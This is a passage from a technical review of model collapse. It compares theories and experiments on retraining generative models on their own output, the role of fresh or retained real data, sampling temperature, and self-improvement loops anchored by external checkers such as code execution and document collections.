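Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation bounds the error in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the π²/6 bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. With enough data, the estimators in this family behave roughly like averages, so the same sum of squares applies to all of them. The proof assumes that the model has the right form and that the distribution of its inputs is known rather than learned. The second assumption fails for a language model trained on its own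 text, because the model generates the contexts as well as the continuations.

The original data make up a share 1/G of the pool at generation G. Retaining them limits the error but does not remove it, because the pool contains the same finite sample every time, and reusing that sample cannot reveal its sampling error. The shares have an infinite sum, which would make the error vanish under the mixture calculation, but that calculation assumes access to the true distribution.

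The synthetic data even make the result worse. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that averaging only the first real batch would keep the original variance, while the variance of the pooled average ends up 64% higher.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows to infinity, so accumulation avoids it. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define it as error much larger than the same amount of real data would give. After 100 generations of accumulation, the pool is 100 times its original size. That many real samples would have cut the variance to 0.01 of its starting value, but accumulation raised it to 1.63 times that value, so the loop has collapsed by this standard.

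### Fixed real data and fresh real data

How large must a fixed set of real data be? Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give a condition for loops that reuse the same real data in every generation. Write λ for the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, ε for the distance between the best model trained on real data and the data themselves, and C for a constant that depends on the training objective. Retraining is stable if

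λ(1 + Cε) < 1/2.

Even with a perfect first model, the stability condition requires more than two real samples for every synthetic one, or an external share above two thirds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with less real data may also be stable. It covers only models that start close to the right answer, but it doesn't require fresh data.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that, under regularity conditions on the model, maximum-likelihood training on finite samples stays accurate for a limited number of generations when data accumulates. That number depends on how many samples each generation has, so the guarantee covers a longer run only if the samples are larger.

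*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a growing pool of training data that also receives fresh real data. The true distribution is a Gaussian with any number of dimensions, and the first model is fitted only to real samples. Each later generation adds a batch in which, on average, a share α_t is real and the current model generates the rest. The next model is fitted to the entire pool, with no labels for which samples are real. This resembles training on web pages of unknown origin.

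They prove that the fitted mean, covariance and distribution all converge to the truth if, and only if,

Σ α_t × (size of the new batch / size of the pool) = ∞.

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly arrived real data. If all batches have the same size, a new batch makes up about 1/t of the pool, and the condition becomes Σα_t/t = ∞. Any constant share above zero satisfies it. The share α_t = 1/ln(t+2) also satisfies it because it tends to zero very slowly, but 1/√t and 1/t shrink too fast.

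This appears to conflict with the mixture model, in which a real share of 1/(t+2) was enough to remove the initial error. The results differ because the mixture model replaces the old data, so each new batch is the whole training set, while in a growing pool each new batch is a shrinking part of it. When real data makes up about 1/t of a batch that is itself 1/t of the pool, its pull is only about 1/t², and that kind of schedule left half of the error in place. If every batch doubled the pool, the newest batch would always be half of it, and a real share of 1/(t+2) would again be enough.

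Accumulation limits noise better than replacement does. Each batch's sampling error affects the average in proportion to the batch's share of the pool, so the total noise stays finite and Turgeman and Tirer need no second condition. The mean squared error of the fitted mean never exceeds twice the first model's under any schedule, even if no real data arrive after the start.

Convergence can be extremely slow, however. For a constant share α and batches of constant size, the mean squared error falls with the size of the pool, N, as follows:

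- in proportion to 1/N if α is above one half, the same rate as with real data alone;
- in proportion to (ln N)/N if α is exactly one half;
- in proportion to 1/N^(2α) if α is below one half.

To halve the error, the pool has to grow 32-fold when the share of real data is 10%, and about 10¹⁵-fold when it is 1%. The error can also rise before it falls. Turgeman and Tirer calculated that, with 20 initial real samples and batches of 10, the error first rose by 25% at a real share of 10% and by 62% at 1%.

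The rate is slow because every model copies early errors into new samples, which then outnumber the real ones, not because real data is scarce. With a real share of 10%, a pool of a million samples contains about 100,000 real ones, but the pooled mean is only about as accurate as the average of 100. A perfect detector of synthetic samples would therefore improve the accuracy about a thousandfold here. When more than half of each batch is real, the benefit of such a detector stays bounded as the pool grows.

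The proof also relies on a fixed true distribution, a model of exactly the right form and flawless sampling. When Turgeman and Tirer tried the scheme on a diffusion model for small photographs, image quality eventually stopped improving if the share of real data was low. Under their theory, quality should have kept improving slowly. They suggest that the simple training procedure or the small model may be responsible.

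### Why other theorems still predict failure

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their analysis of regression and simplified neural networks, mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic fraction of the training data shrinks to zero. Reweighting the data doesn't help either, unless it removes nearly all of the synthetic data.

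The papers disagree because they mean different things by "synthetic". Dohmatob and colleagues use the word for any data whose distribution differs from the real one, and the difference does not shrink as the training set grows. If 10% of temperature readings come from a thermometer that reads one degree too high, the average will be 0.1 degrees too high no matter how many readings there are. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the current model generates the synthetic data, so the difference shrinks as real data correct the model.

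Real loops may contain both random noise and consistent bias. Suppose that a flaw in generation makes every model's outputs one degree warmer than the model's fitted mean, and that real data make up 10% of each training target. After one generation the error is 0.9 degrees. Each later model adds another degree to outputs that are already too warm, so the error rises toward 9 degrees, the solution of e = 0.9(e + 1). More samples would not lower this figure. In general, if real data make up a share α of each target, a repeated bias b settles at b(1 − α)/α, so a small share limits consistent bias much less effectively than random noise.

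Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally degrade more when synthetic data differ substantially from real data. This pattern can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly.

Amin and colleagues study empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of choosing whichever model makes the fewest errors on the training data. For estimating a mean, this means taking the pooled average, and they find the same change in the rate of convergence when the share of real data crosses one half. This result does not depend on the bell curve, because they make almost no assumption about the distribution. For classification, however, the error may never vanish if less than half of the new labels are real.

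The counterexample has only three possible inputs, one of them rare. Each round supplies n labelled examples, and each example has a 1/n chance of being the rare input. With n = 10, there is a 35% chance that the rare input is missing from the first round. If it is missing, the model has to guess its label. Suppose the model guesses wrong. When the rare input turns up later, it gets the true label with probability α and the current model's label otherwise. The next model adopts whichever label is more common for that input in the pool.

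The lead of wrong labels over right ones then follows a random walk that rises with probability 1 − α and falls with probability α. If α is below one half, the walk tends upwards, and the chance that it starts with a wrong label and never returns to zero is 1 − 2α, or 80% when a tenth of the labels are real. Amin and colleagues prove that the expected long-run error is at least this probability divided by 8n, which gives 1% for n = 10. More rounds do not reduce that minimum, but a larger first sample would.

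Outside information can be present in the data and have no effect if the answer is decided by majority vote, because the answer stays the same until real labels outnumber false ones. With an average, every real sample changes the result, however small its weight.

Amin and colleagues show that other algorithms can recover the correct classifier for any positive share of real labels. One of them occasionally releases a classifier that labels examples at random, and trains only on data from those rounds. The synthetic labels are then right half of the time, so the real labels make the correct answer the more common one. Another compares each label with the previous model's prediction. A label that differs from the prediction must be real, because the synthetic labels come from that model. Both algorithms ignore limits on computation and require access to past models, and the comparison method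 also needs to know the share of synthetic labels. They still show that the failure comes from how the learner pools the data rather than from a lack of information.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a related problem in variable screening, where analysts discard most of the candidate variables before fitting a model. Recursive labels can change the ranking of the variables so much that relevant ones are discarded, and later fits can't use them. Accumulating data prevents this if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the pooled data and the sample is large enough to detect the difference. If the ranking has reversed, adding more data only reinforces the wrong order.

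The source of synthetic data also matters when several models learn from one another. Wu and colleagues represent such a system as a network with an arrow from each source to the models it trains. A source is stable if it never retrains, as with real data or a frozen model once trained on real data. A model doesn't need direct access to a stable source, because the information can pass through other models. But access alone is not enough. In one of their examples, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on itself, and both models collapse because the second model's errors keep growing and reach the first in every round.

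### Diversity and correction are separate jobs

Real data are varied, so adding them to the loop restores outcomes that the model no longer produces. They are also informative, so they correct the frequencies of the outcomes it still produces. Other kinds of outside information may have only one of these effects.

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Jingwei Chen, 2025) shows this separation, although it often treats the two as one. In its framework, each generation mixes a sample from the current model with an "entropy reservoir", a broad distribution with weight λ, and the next model is fitted to the mixture. The reservoir can be real data, human feedback, a teacher model's output or a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability.

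The entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies. If the successor fits its target exactly, its entropy is therefore at least λ times that of the reservoir, however small the sample. For the weather model with λ = 0.1, a reservoir of true data with an entropy of 1.5 bits keeps the successor's entropy at or above 0.15 bits. A uniform distribution over the three forecasts has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so it guarantees a slightly higher minimum than the true data, even though it carries no information about the weather.

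That judgement is flawed because a loop can be stable and produce varied output while making a correct model wrong. In the mixture recursion without sampling error, the model converges to the distribution the outside data comes from. If that distribution is uniform, the weather model starts with the true frequencies of 1/2 sun, 1/4 rain and 1/4 snow but ends up forecasting each a third of the time, which is more varied than the actual weather.

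The paper's claim about loops without a reservoir is less secure. Chen argues that their entropy falls at a geometric rate, but the proof requires a minimum for the average distance between a model and a sample of its outputs, and Chen establishes only a maximum. For example, if a model always forecasts sun, its samples match it exactly, so the distance is zero and its entropy is already zero and can't fall further.

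One of Chen's experiments measured diversity and accuracy separately. A small language model, distilgpt2, trained repeatedly on text it had generated from a few fixed prompts. In the closed loop, when the model chose its words at random from the 20 most likely candidates, the text kept some of its variety, but the model became drastically worse at predicting real text. With a reservoir weight of 0.1, both diversity and accuracy remained good. The experiment did not include a uniform reservoir, so it cannot show how a language model would fare if the reservoir added only variety.

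A uniform reservoir can still be useful if something else provides the correction. Chen trained agents to find the best position on a line that had a small peak of reward at −2 and a higher one at 4, with a region of low reward between them. Agents with almost no added randomness settled at the lower peak. Agents with a uniform reservoir of weight 0.2 tried a wider range of positions and reached the higher peak. The reservoir contained no information about where that peak was, so the correction came from the reward, which distinguished better positions from worse ones.

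A proof checker cannot supply a valid proof that the model never produces, so a loop that depends on the checker needs another source of variety.

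## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Neural networks bring two complications that the simple models lack. Developers usually start each generation from a model that has already been trained, and the knowledge it retains can slow a loop's decline. Developers also usually favour likely outputs, which tend to read or look better, over sampling exactly in proportion to the model's probabilities, and this speeds up the decline.

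### The first language-model loop

The best-known experiment, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated each experiment five times.

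Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 on the articles before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. For later generations trained only on generated text, the researchers report a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that perplexity rose by that much. If so, the later models were clearly worse than the one fine-tuned on real text but still much better than the original OPT-125m.

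In another version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This version also trained the first model for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text.

The researchers also used the first model to measure the probability of text generated by later models. A growing share of that text was very likely under the first model, which indicates a loss of variety. But a few passages were so improbable that the first model would never have produced them, so the later models were also making new errors. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

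Every prompt came from a real article, so the model never had to invent its own contexts, and the researchers used a test on real text to choose which model served as the base for later generations. Both features make collapse less likely, and the researchers note that it could be worse in practice. But they also made collapse more likely by generating text with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The resulting training text was more typical than text sampled directly from the model.

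### Sampling that favours typical outputs

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar loops with image generators, including one trained on photographs of faces. They compared loops with no real images, with a fixed set of real images, and with new real images in every generation. Only a sufficient supply of new real images preserved both quality and diversity. When they set the generators to favour typical images, the images kept their quality for longer but diversity shrank faster.

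Language models usually control this preference with a temperature T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.7, the weather model, which gives "sun" a probability of 50%, produces it in 57% of its outputs. If each successor copies the previous model's output frequencies perfectly and uses the same temperature, the share rises to 67% in the next generation and 97% by the fifth. By then V, the chance that two forecasts differ, has fallen by about 90%. With 1,000 forecasts per generation, sampling error alone would have reduced it by only 0.5%.

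When a network loses most of its variety within a few generations, the sampling settings are more likely to be the cause than the size of the training set. When the experiment is repeated, sampling error from a small training set leads different runs towards different forecasts, while a low temperature leads all of them towards "sun", the most likely forecast at the start.

### Replacement and accumulation in practice

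Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their theory of accumulation by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each generation's text, the error on real stories rose with each generation. When they added the new text to the original stories and earlier generated text, the error stayed roughly level. Diffusion models that generate molecular structures behaved similarly.

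Training on a growing pool takes more compute with each generation, so Joshua Kazdan and colleagues tried holding the amount constant in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). They kept all the data in the pool but trained each generation on a random subset of fixed size. In their experiments, which included fine-tuning a language model, performance on real data declined slowly, whereas replacing the data each generation led to rapid collapse.

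A repeated bias may be one reason for that slow decline. Suppose again that each model's forecasts come out one degree warmer than the data it was trained on. If each round's forecasts replace the training data, the data are 9 degrees too warm after nine rounds and 99 degrees too warm after 99. If the forecasts are instead added to a growing pool in batches of equal size, the first round raises the pool's average by 1/2 degree, the second by 1/3, the third by 1/4 and so on. The total is about 1.9 degrees after nine rounds and 4.2 degrees after 99. This error grows only logarithmically, but it has no upper limit, so accumulation limits random error but not a consistent bias. Training on a random subset of the pool leaves this average unchanged and adds sampling noise.

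### Restarting from the base model or inheriting its weights

A developer can also choose which weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, each successor starts from. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared two loops that differed only in this choice. Both used OPT-125m and about 1,000 passages of technical documentation, such as guides to the programming language Rust. In each of 50 generations, the current model continued every passage, and its successor trained only on the continuations. One loop fine-tuned the original OPT-125m every time, while the other fine-tuned the previous generation's model.

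To measure diversity, the researchers put the same questions to every generation and used a fixed encoder to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 384-dimensional space. Their main measure is the logarithm of a determinant that grows with the volume these points fill, so it falls when the answers become more alike.

After 50 generations, this logarithm had fallen by 151 in the loop that restarted and by 1,537 in the loop that inherited its weights. If the decline were spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, the cloud's width in each dimension would have shrunk by about 18% in the first loop and 86% in the second.

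Nearly all of the restarting loop's loss of diversity came early, although Gu and colleagues describe the loop as gradually contracting. Their measure had fallen by 139 at generation 5 and by 159 at generation 8, and then fluctuated without a clear trend. In this report's terms, the loop stagnated at a lower level of diversity. A likely reason is that OPT-125m's original weights are an outside anchor, since they contain what the model learned from human text and the loop cannot change them.

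The inheriting loop was much more erratic. Its measure was down by 656 at generation 11, 266 at generation 16, 1,223 at generation 20, 305 at generation 35 and 2,192 at generation 42. The published results contain one run of each loop, so the final tenfold difference depends partly on where the experiment stopped. However, the inheriting loop was well below the other in almost every generation after the sixth.

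The gap between the two loops is smaller on simpler measures. The share of word pairs in the answers that were unique fell from about 73% to 33% with restarts and from about 72% to 25% with inherited weights. Gu and colleagues also computed the chance that two randomly chosen phrases are identical, which is 1 − V for phrases. It rose from 0.01% to 1.3% with restarts and to 9.7% with inherited weights. V was still about 0.90 with inherited weights, so a team tracking only V would have seen a modest decline while the answers lost most of their range of meaning.

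### Silent collapse

A model retrained in a loop can also make narrower predictions while its standard test scores hold steady or improve. Zhang (2026) names this pattern in the title of *Silent Collapse* and argues that the narrowing can serve as an early warning.

The clearest data come from GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, retrained for ten generations on Wikitext-2. Zhang measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, on a fixed set of prompts, and measured perplexity on real text. The table gives entropy first and perplexity second.

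| Generation | No regulation | 10% real text in each generation | Regulated by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 / 25.7 | 2.15 / 27.8 | 3.07 / 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 / 25.2 | 1.71 / 34.0 | 2.63 / 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 / 130.0 | 1.98 / 31.9 | 2.55 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

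Without regulation, entropy fell from the start, but perplexity improved for two generations before performance collapsed. A team that checked only perplexity would have approved generations 1 and 2. With 10% real text, entropy dropped sharply at first but then recovered, and perplexity ended slightly better than it began.

Falling entropy is less clearly a useful warning. The unregulated model had an entropy of 2.64 at generation 2, shortly before it collapsed, but the regulated model had almost the same entropy, 2.63, at generation 3 and did not collapse. Successful fine-tuning also lowers entropy somewhat, because a model's predictions become less uncertain as it learns its subject.

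How much warning falling entropy gives before visible collapse depends on the thresholds. Zhang sets the alarm, which marks the start of the hidden phase, at the point where entropy falls below half its starting value. Visible collapse begins when perplexity permanently exceeds five times its best value. In the main experiment, five runs of a smaller model on children's stories, the median run reached these points at generations 4 and 6. But a fivefold rise is a lenient standard. By the same definitions, GPT-2 reached the alarm at generation 4 and collapse at generation 7, although its perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4. The published quartiles also imply that in at least one story run, entropy crossed its threshold no earlier than perplexity did, which contradicts Zhang's statement that the alarm came first in all five.

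Zhang's remedy lowers the share of model-written text as entropy falls. It kept perplexity on the children's stories at about 12, while all the unregulated runs collapsed. Zhang presents this as partial prevention without continued access to pristine real data, but the regulated runs used only 27% model-written text on average, and the rest was apparently the original stories. Adjusting the share in response to entropy also seemed to contribute little. Shuffling the adjustments at random gave about the same result, and a constant 27% gave a slightly better perplexity of 11. Zhang fairly replies that nobody would know the right constant in advance, but a developer could choose a cautious one, since even a constant 50% prevented collapse.

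In another of Zhang's tests, collapse was largely reversible once enough real text returned, although the *Nature* paper's abstract calls the defects irreversible. Zhang took the models at generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one collapsing run and retrained each on a mixture of model-written and real stories. With 0.5% real text and a short training run, the generation 2 model reached a perplexity of 64 and the generation 8 model a worse 124. With 10% real text and a full-length run, all four ended between 37 and 41, still well above the 12 of the regulated runs.

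### Forecasting the loss of a rare type

Both of these warnings rely on watching a loop as it runs. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) instead try to calculate beforehand how likely a loop is to lose a rare type of output.

Each generation in their experiments trains on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are new real examples and the rest come from the previous model. In the image version, most pictures show T-shirts and a minority show bags. The researchers define a core of especially typical bags, which contains about half of all real bags. A run fails if, after six rounds, the model produces core bags at less than half their true rate.

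The forecast starts with sampling theory, which gives the exact probability of every possible number of bags and core bags in the next training set, given what the current model produces. No such formula exists for the network's behaviour, so the researchers train many models for one generation on sets with different numbers of bags and record what each produces. Combining the two gives the probability of moving from any count to any other in one generation. Applying those probabilities six times gives the risk of failure over six generations.

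They fixed their forecasts before running the full loops, then ran 192 to 576 independent loops for each setting below. Bags made up 20% of the real data.

| Real images per round (of 128) | Noise added to generated images | Forecast failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| 72 | no | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| 72 | yes | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| 112 | yes | 10.3% | 7.8% |

Some failures would occur even without a loop. A perfect copy of 128 real images would contain too few core bags about 2.4% of the time by chance.

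The noise randomly disturbed the generator's internal description of each image. This turned some T-shirts into pictures that a classifier labelled as bags, which raised the share of bags among the returned images by about 2.3 percentage points per round. It also made typical bags less typical, which lowered the share of core bags by about 3.7 points. After six rounds, core bags had fallen to 57% of their true rate, but a count of all bags would not have revealed the problem because more than a fifth of the model's images still counted as bags.

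Zhang and colleagues also tested ten kinds of generator on points in a plane. For nine of them, the forecast risk differed from the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method that removes noise without adding new randomness. In the DDIM loop, stray outputs accumulated each round until they made up 47% of the outputs on the rare side. The model's response to a given training set therefore changed between rounds, although the forecasting method assumes it stays the same.

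The term "single-generation" is not strictly accurate, because the calibration also uses short pilot loops of up to five rounds. The number of training runs is a more serious obstacle. One of the image forecasts required 5,694 runs and had an average error of about 4 points. It was more accurate than estimating the risk from complete loops and took less than a third as much training, but no developer could train a large language model thousands of times for a forecast.

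The other warnings may not come early either. By generation 5 of the experiment with technical documentation, the diversity measure had fallen by 127 in the loop that later contracted severely and by 139 in the loop that levelled off. The measure did not distinguish the two loops until generation 7, when the severe contraction was already under way. A drop in diversity shows that a loop has narrowed, but to predict whether it will keep narrowing, a developer also needs to know what outside information the loop receives and how it samples.

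### What counts as collapse

Researchers who agree on such results can still disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines collapse as declining performance. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) counts a method as mitigating the problem if the expected error stays below some limit, and as preventing it only if later generations are on average at least as good as the first.

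By that distinction, accumulation counts as mitigation but not prevention, because it lets random error grow, but only up to a limit. GPT-2 in its second unregulated generation is harder to classify. Its perplexity had improved, so it had not collapsed by Xie and Hu's definition, but it may already have been in early collapse if the entropy it lost came from rare cases.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues examine these inconsistencies in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). They count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. More importantly, they argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the assumption that developers discard their real data in every generation, and that several of the predicted catastrophes are easy to avoid. Much of the support for this view comes from the accumulation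 experiments by Gerstgrasser and Kazdan, whose papers Schaeffer co-authored.

The main reply is that a stable average can hide the loss of rare cases. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of a model's test text, and the model's perplexity on it doubles. An overall perplexity of 20 would rise only to about 20.014. Even if perplexity on the topic rose tenfold, the overall figure would be about 20.05, too small a change to notice. Yet a model may be useful to someone because it knows about a rare disease or a language with few speakers.

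This objection is right about what average loss can show, and the bag experiment demonstrates the effect in a trained network. But the experiment does not establish that the effect would be large in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained on 128 images at a time, so a typical batch contained only about 13 core bags, and chance alone could easily halve that number. A developer with millions of examples faces the same problem only for types that are about a hundred thousand times rarer. Their loops also did not keep old data. A long loop that accumulates data, uses a large training set and is scored separately on rare topics would settle the dispute.

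Xie and Hu, by contrast, overstate the danger when they write that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Zhang's retraining test contradicts the first claim, at least for small models, and the stable runs with half model-written text show that the second does not always hold.

### Narrowing and drift across runs

Zenil predicts two effects, entropy decay and variance amplification, and the experiments provide much more evidence about entropy decay. To observe variance amplification, or drift, researchers have to run the same loop many times and compare where the runs end up.

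| Experiment | Generations | Independent runs | What the published results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125m | up to 9 | 5 | accuracy and typicality of the text |
| Gu and colleagues, OPT-125m | 50 | 1 per loop | diversity of answers |
| Zhang, children's stories | length not stated | 5 | entropy and accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, bags | 6 | 192 to 576 per setting | share of runs that lose typical bags |

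Gu and colleagues use "drift" to mean the change in their diversity measure since the first generation. It can be large even if every run changes in exactly the same way.

Loss of diversity within a run and divergence between runs go together when sampling error is the only cause, as in the simple models. But a low sampling temperature narrows every run towards the same outputs, so diversity can fall without the runs diverging. Most of the text experiments used beam search, a low temperature or a rule that excludes unlikely words, so their loss of diversity is weak evidence of how far separate runs would diverge.

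Zhang's five unregulated runs on children's stories weakly suggest that models can diverge by settling on different outputs. The runs' final entropy was nearly identical, averaging 0.317 with a standard deviation of 0.021, but their final perplexity averaged 189 million with a standard deviation of 321 million. The runs had become about equally narrow but differed widely in how badly they predicted real text, as one would expect if their outputs differed. However, perplexity becomes extremely sensitive once a model gives real text almost no probability, so small differences between similar models could produce the same scatter.

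The bag experiment comes closest to a proper measurement because it has enough runs to estimate how often a loop fails. But the failure rate can rise either because the share of core bags falls in every run or because individual runs scatter more widely around an unchanged average. Publishing the average and variance of that share for each generation would separate the two. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by pooling the text of many independent runs. If the pooled text was still as varied as the original, the runs would have drifted apart by chance. If it was no more varied than the text of a single run, something in the training or sampling must have pushed them all in the same direction.

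## Experiments with an external checker

An external checker can steer a self-improvement loop even when the model writes all of its own training data, because the checker's verdicts determine which outputs the next generation learns from. Experiments with checkers can therefore show whether a fixed outside reference stabilises the loop, and whether that reference has to be deterministic (always giving the same verdict on the same output).

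### Forty-eight hidden rules

Zenil and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They generated 11,250 simple rules, each producing a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and chose 48 as hidden targets. For each target, a program started with the first eight bits and searched for rules that fitted them. It then added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 cycles, and the researchers scored its predictions for 64 further bits.

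The added bit came from a different source in each of three loops. In the closed loop, it came from the rule the program currently favoured. The other two loops received true values, one at random positions and the other where the leading candidate rules disagreed most.

| Source of the added bits | Final accuracy | Rules identified exactly | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's favoured rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
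| True values, random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| True values, chosen positions | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

The averages count a rule that the program never identified as 15 cycles.

The closed loop stagnated but did not decay, which follows from its design. The favoured rule predicts a bit and the program accepts that bit as evidence, so the rule still fits. Each cycle can only eliminate rival rules that predicted a different bit, so the list of candidates shrinks while accuracy stays the same. All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so checking internal consistency would not have distinguished them.

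The anchored loops also received up to 14 more true bits than the closed loop, so the test shows the value of true information rather than of checking itself. Zenil and colleagues do not state whether the queried positions could be among the 64 scored bits. Even if all 14 were, copying them would have raised accuracy only from 53.8% to about 64%, so most of the gain must have come from identifying the rule.

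The comparison between random and chosen positions is fairer because both loops received one true bit per cycle. Choosing the positions saved more than two cycles on average. If the 11,250 rules were spread evenly over the 256 possible eight-bit openings, about 44 rules would fit each opening. Five or six well-chosen yes-or-no answers can separate 44 candidates.

In another test on 48 targets, the researchers limited the evidence to the first 16 bits and let the program search through longer and longer rules. Averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the evidence gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same bits. More computation therefore helped without new evidence. But 16 bits still left most rules unidentified in this test, whereas the loop that chose its positions identified the rule with about 13 true bits on average.

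Both tests were generous to the program, since the true rule was always on its list and the outside answers were always right.

### How selection changes the next model

Checkers usually don't supply answers. Instead, the model draws several outputs, the checker tests them, and training keeps those that pass. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and that the checker accepts a share φ of right answers and a share ψ of wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong among the accepted answers is

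pφ / [(1 − p)ψ].

If a successor copies the accepted answers, its odds of being right are therefore φ/ψ times its predecessor's. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds triple in each round. A model that starts at 10% accuracy then reaches 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four rounds. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy stays the same. If p is zero, no checker of this kind can help.

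Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts as rewards. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. At 50%, nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers, so questions of medium difficulty are the most useful.

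Selection treats all outputs that pass the check equally. If a model can produce two valid proofs of a theorem, the checker accepts both, and their relative frequencies still change by chance, as frequencies did in the weather model. Even with a perfect checker, the loop can end up always producing the same valid proof.

### From game rules to running code

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of each game determined the winner. Later methods applied a similar check to language models. In STaR (2022), a model writes explanations for its answers and trains on those that lead to the known correct answer. ReST-EM (2023) repeatedly samples solutions to mathematics and programming problems, checks them, and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Both methods need people to prepare the problems.

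*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program and records the output. The model then has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer. The researchers supplied only one program at the start, which returns its input unchanged.

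The model also receives a reward for writing useful problems. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise it is 1 minus the model's success rate. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a problem the model solves in an eighth of its attempts.

The 7-billion-parameter code version of Qwen2.5 improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics benchmarks. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training problem was about code. The 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter code versions gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human-prepared problems. The size of the improvement therefore depends on more than having a good checker.

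### Documents as a reference

Running code can check an answer only if a program can compute it. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader reference, a collection of 20,000 documents. One copy of the model reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text. Another copy answers without seeing the passage. The question-writer's reward is highest when about half of the answers are right.

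The questions became harder during training. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the model at first generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which appears in the passage. Later it generated a question that required using ratios to calculate the distance from an imaginary planet with perfect eclipses to its star.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with Absolute Zero and with R-Zero, in which the model supplies both questions and answers. The scores are averages over mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

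| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest score each time, but R-Zero achieved between 41% and 79% of SPICE's gain without an outside reference. Much of the early improvement in such loops therefore needs no external correction, and scores from a limited period of training are weak evidence about stability. R-Zero's later decline is better evidence that an outside reference matters.

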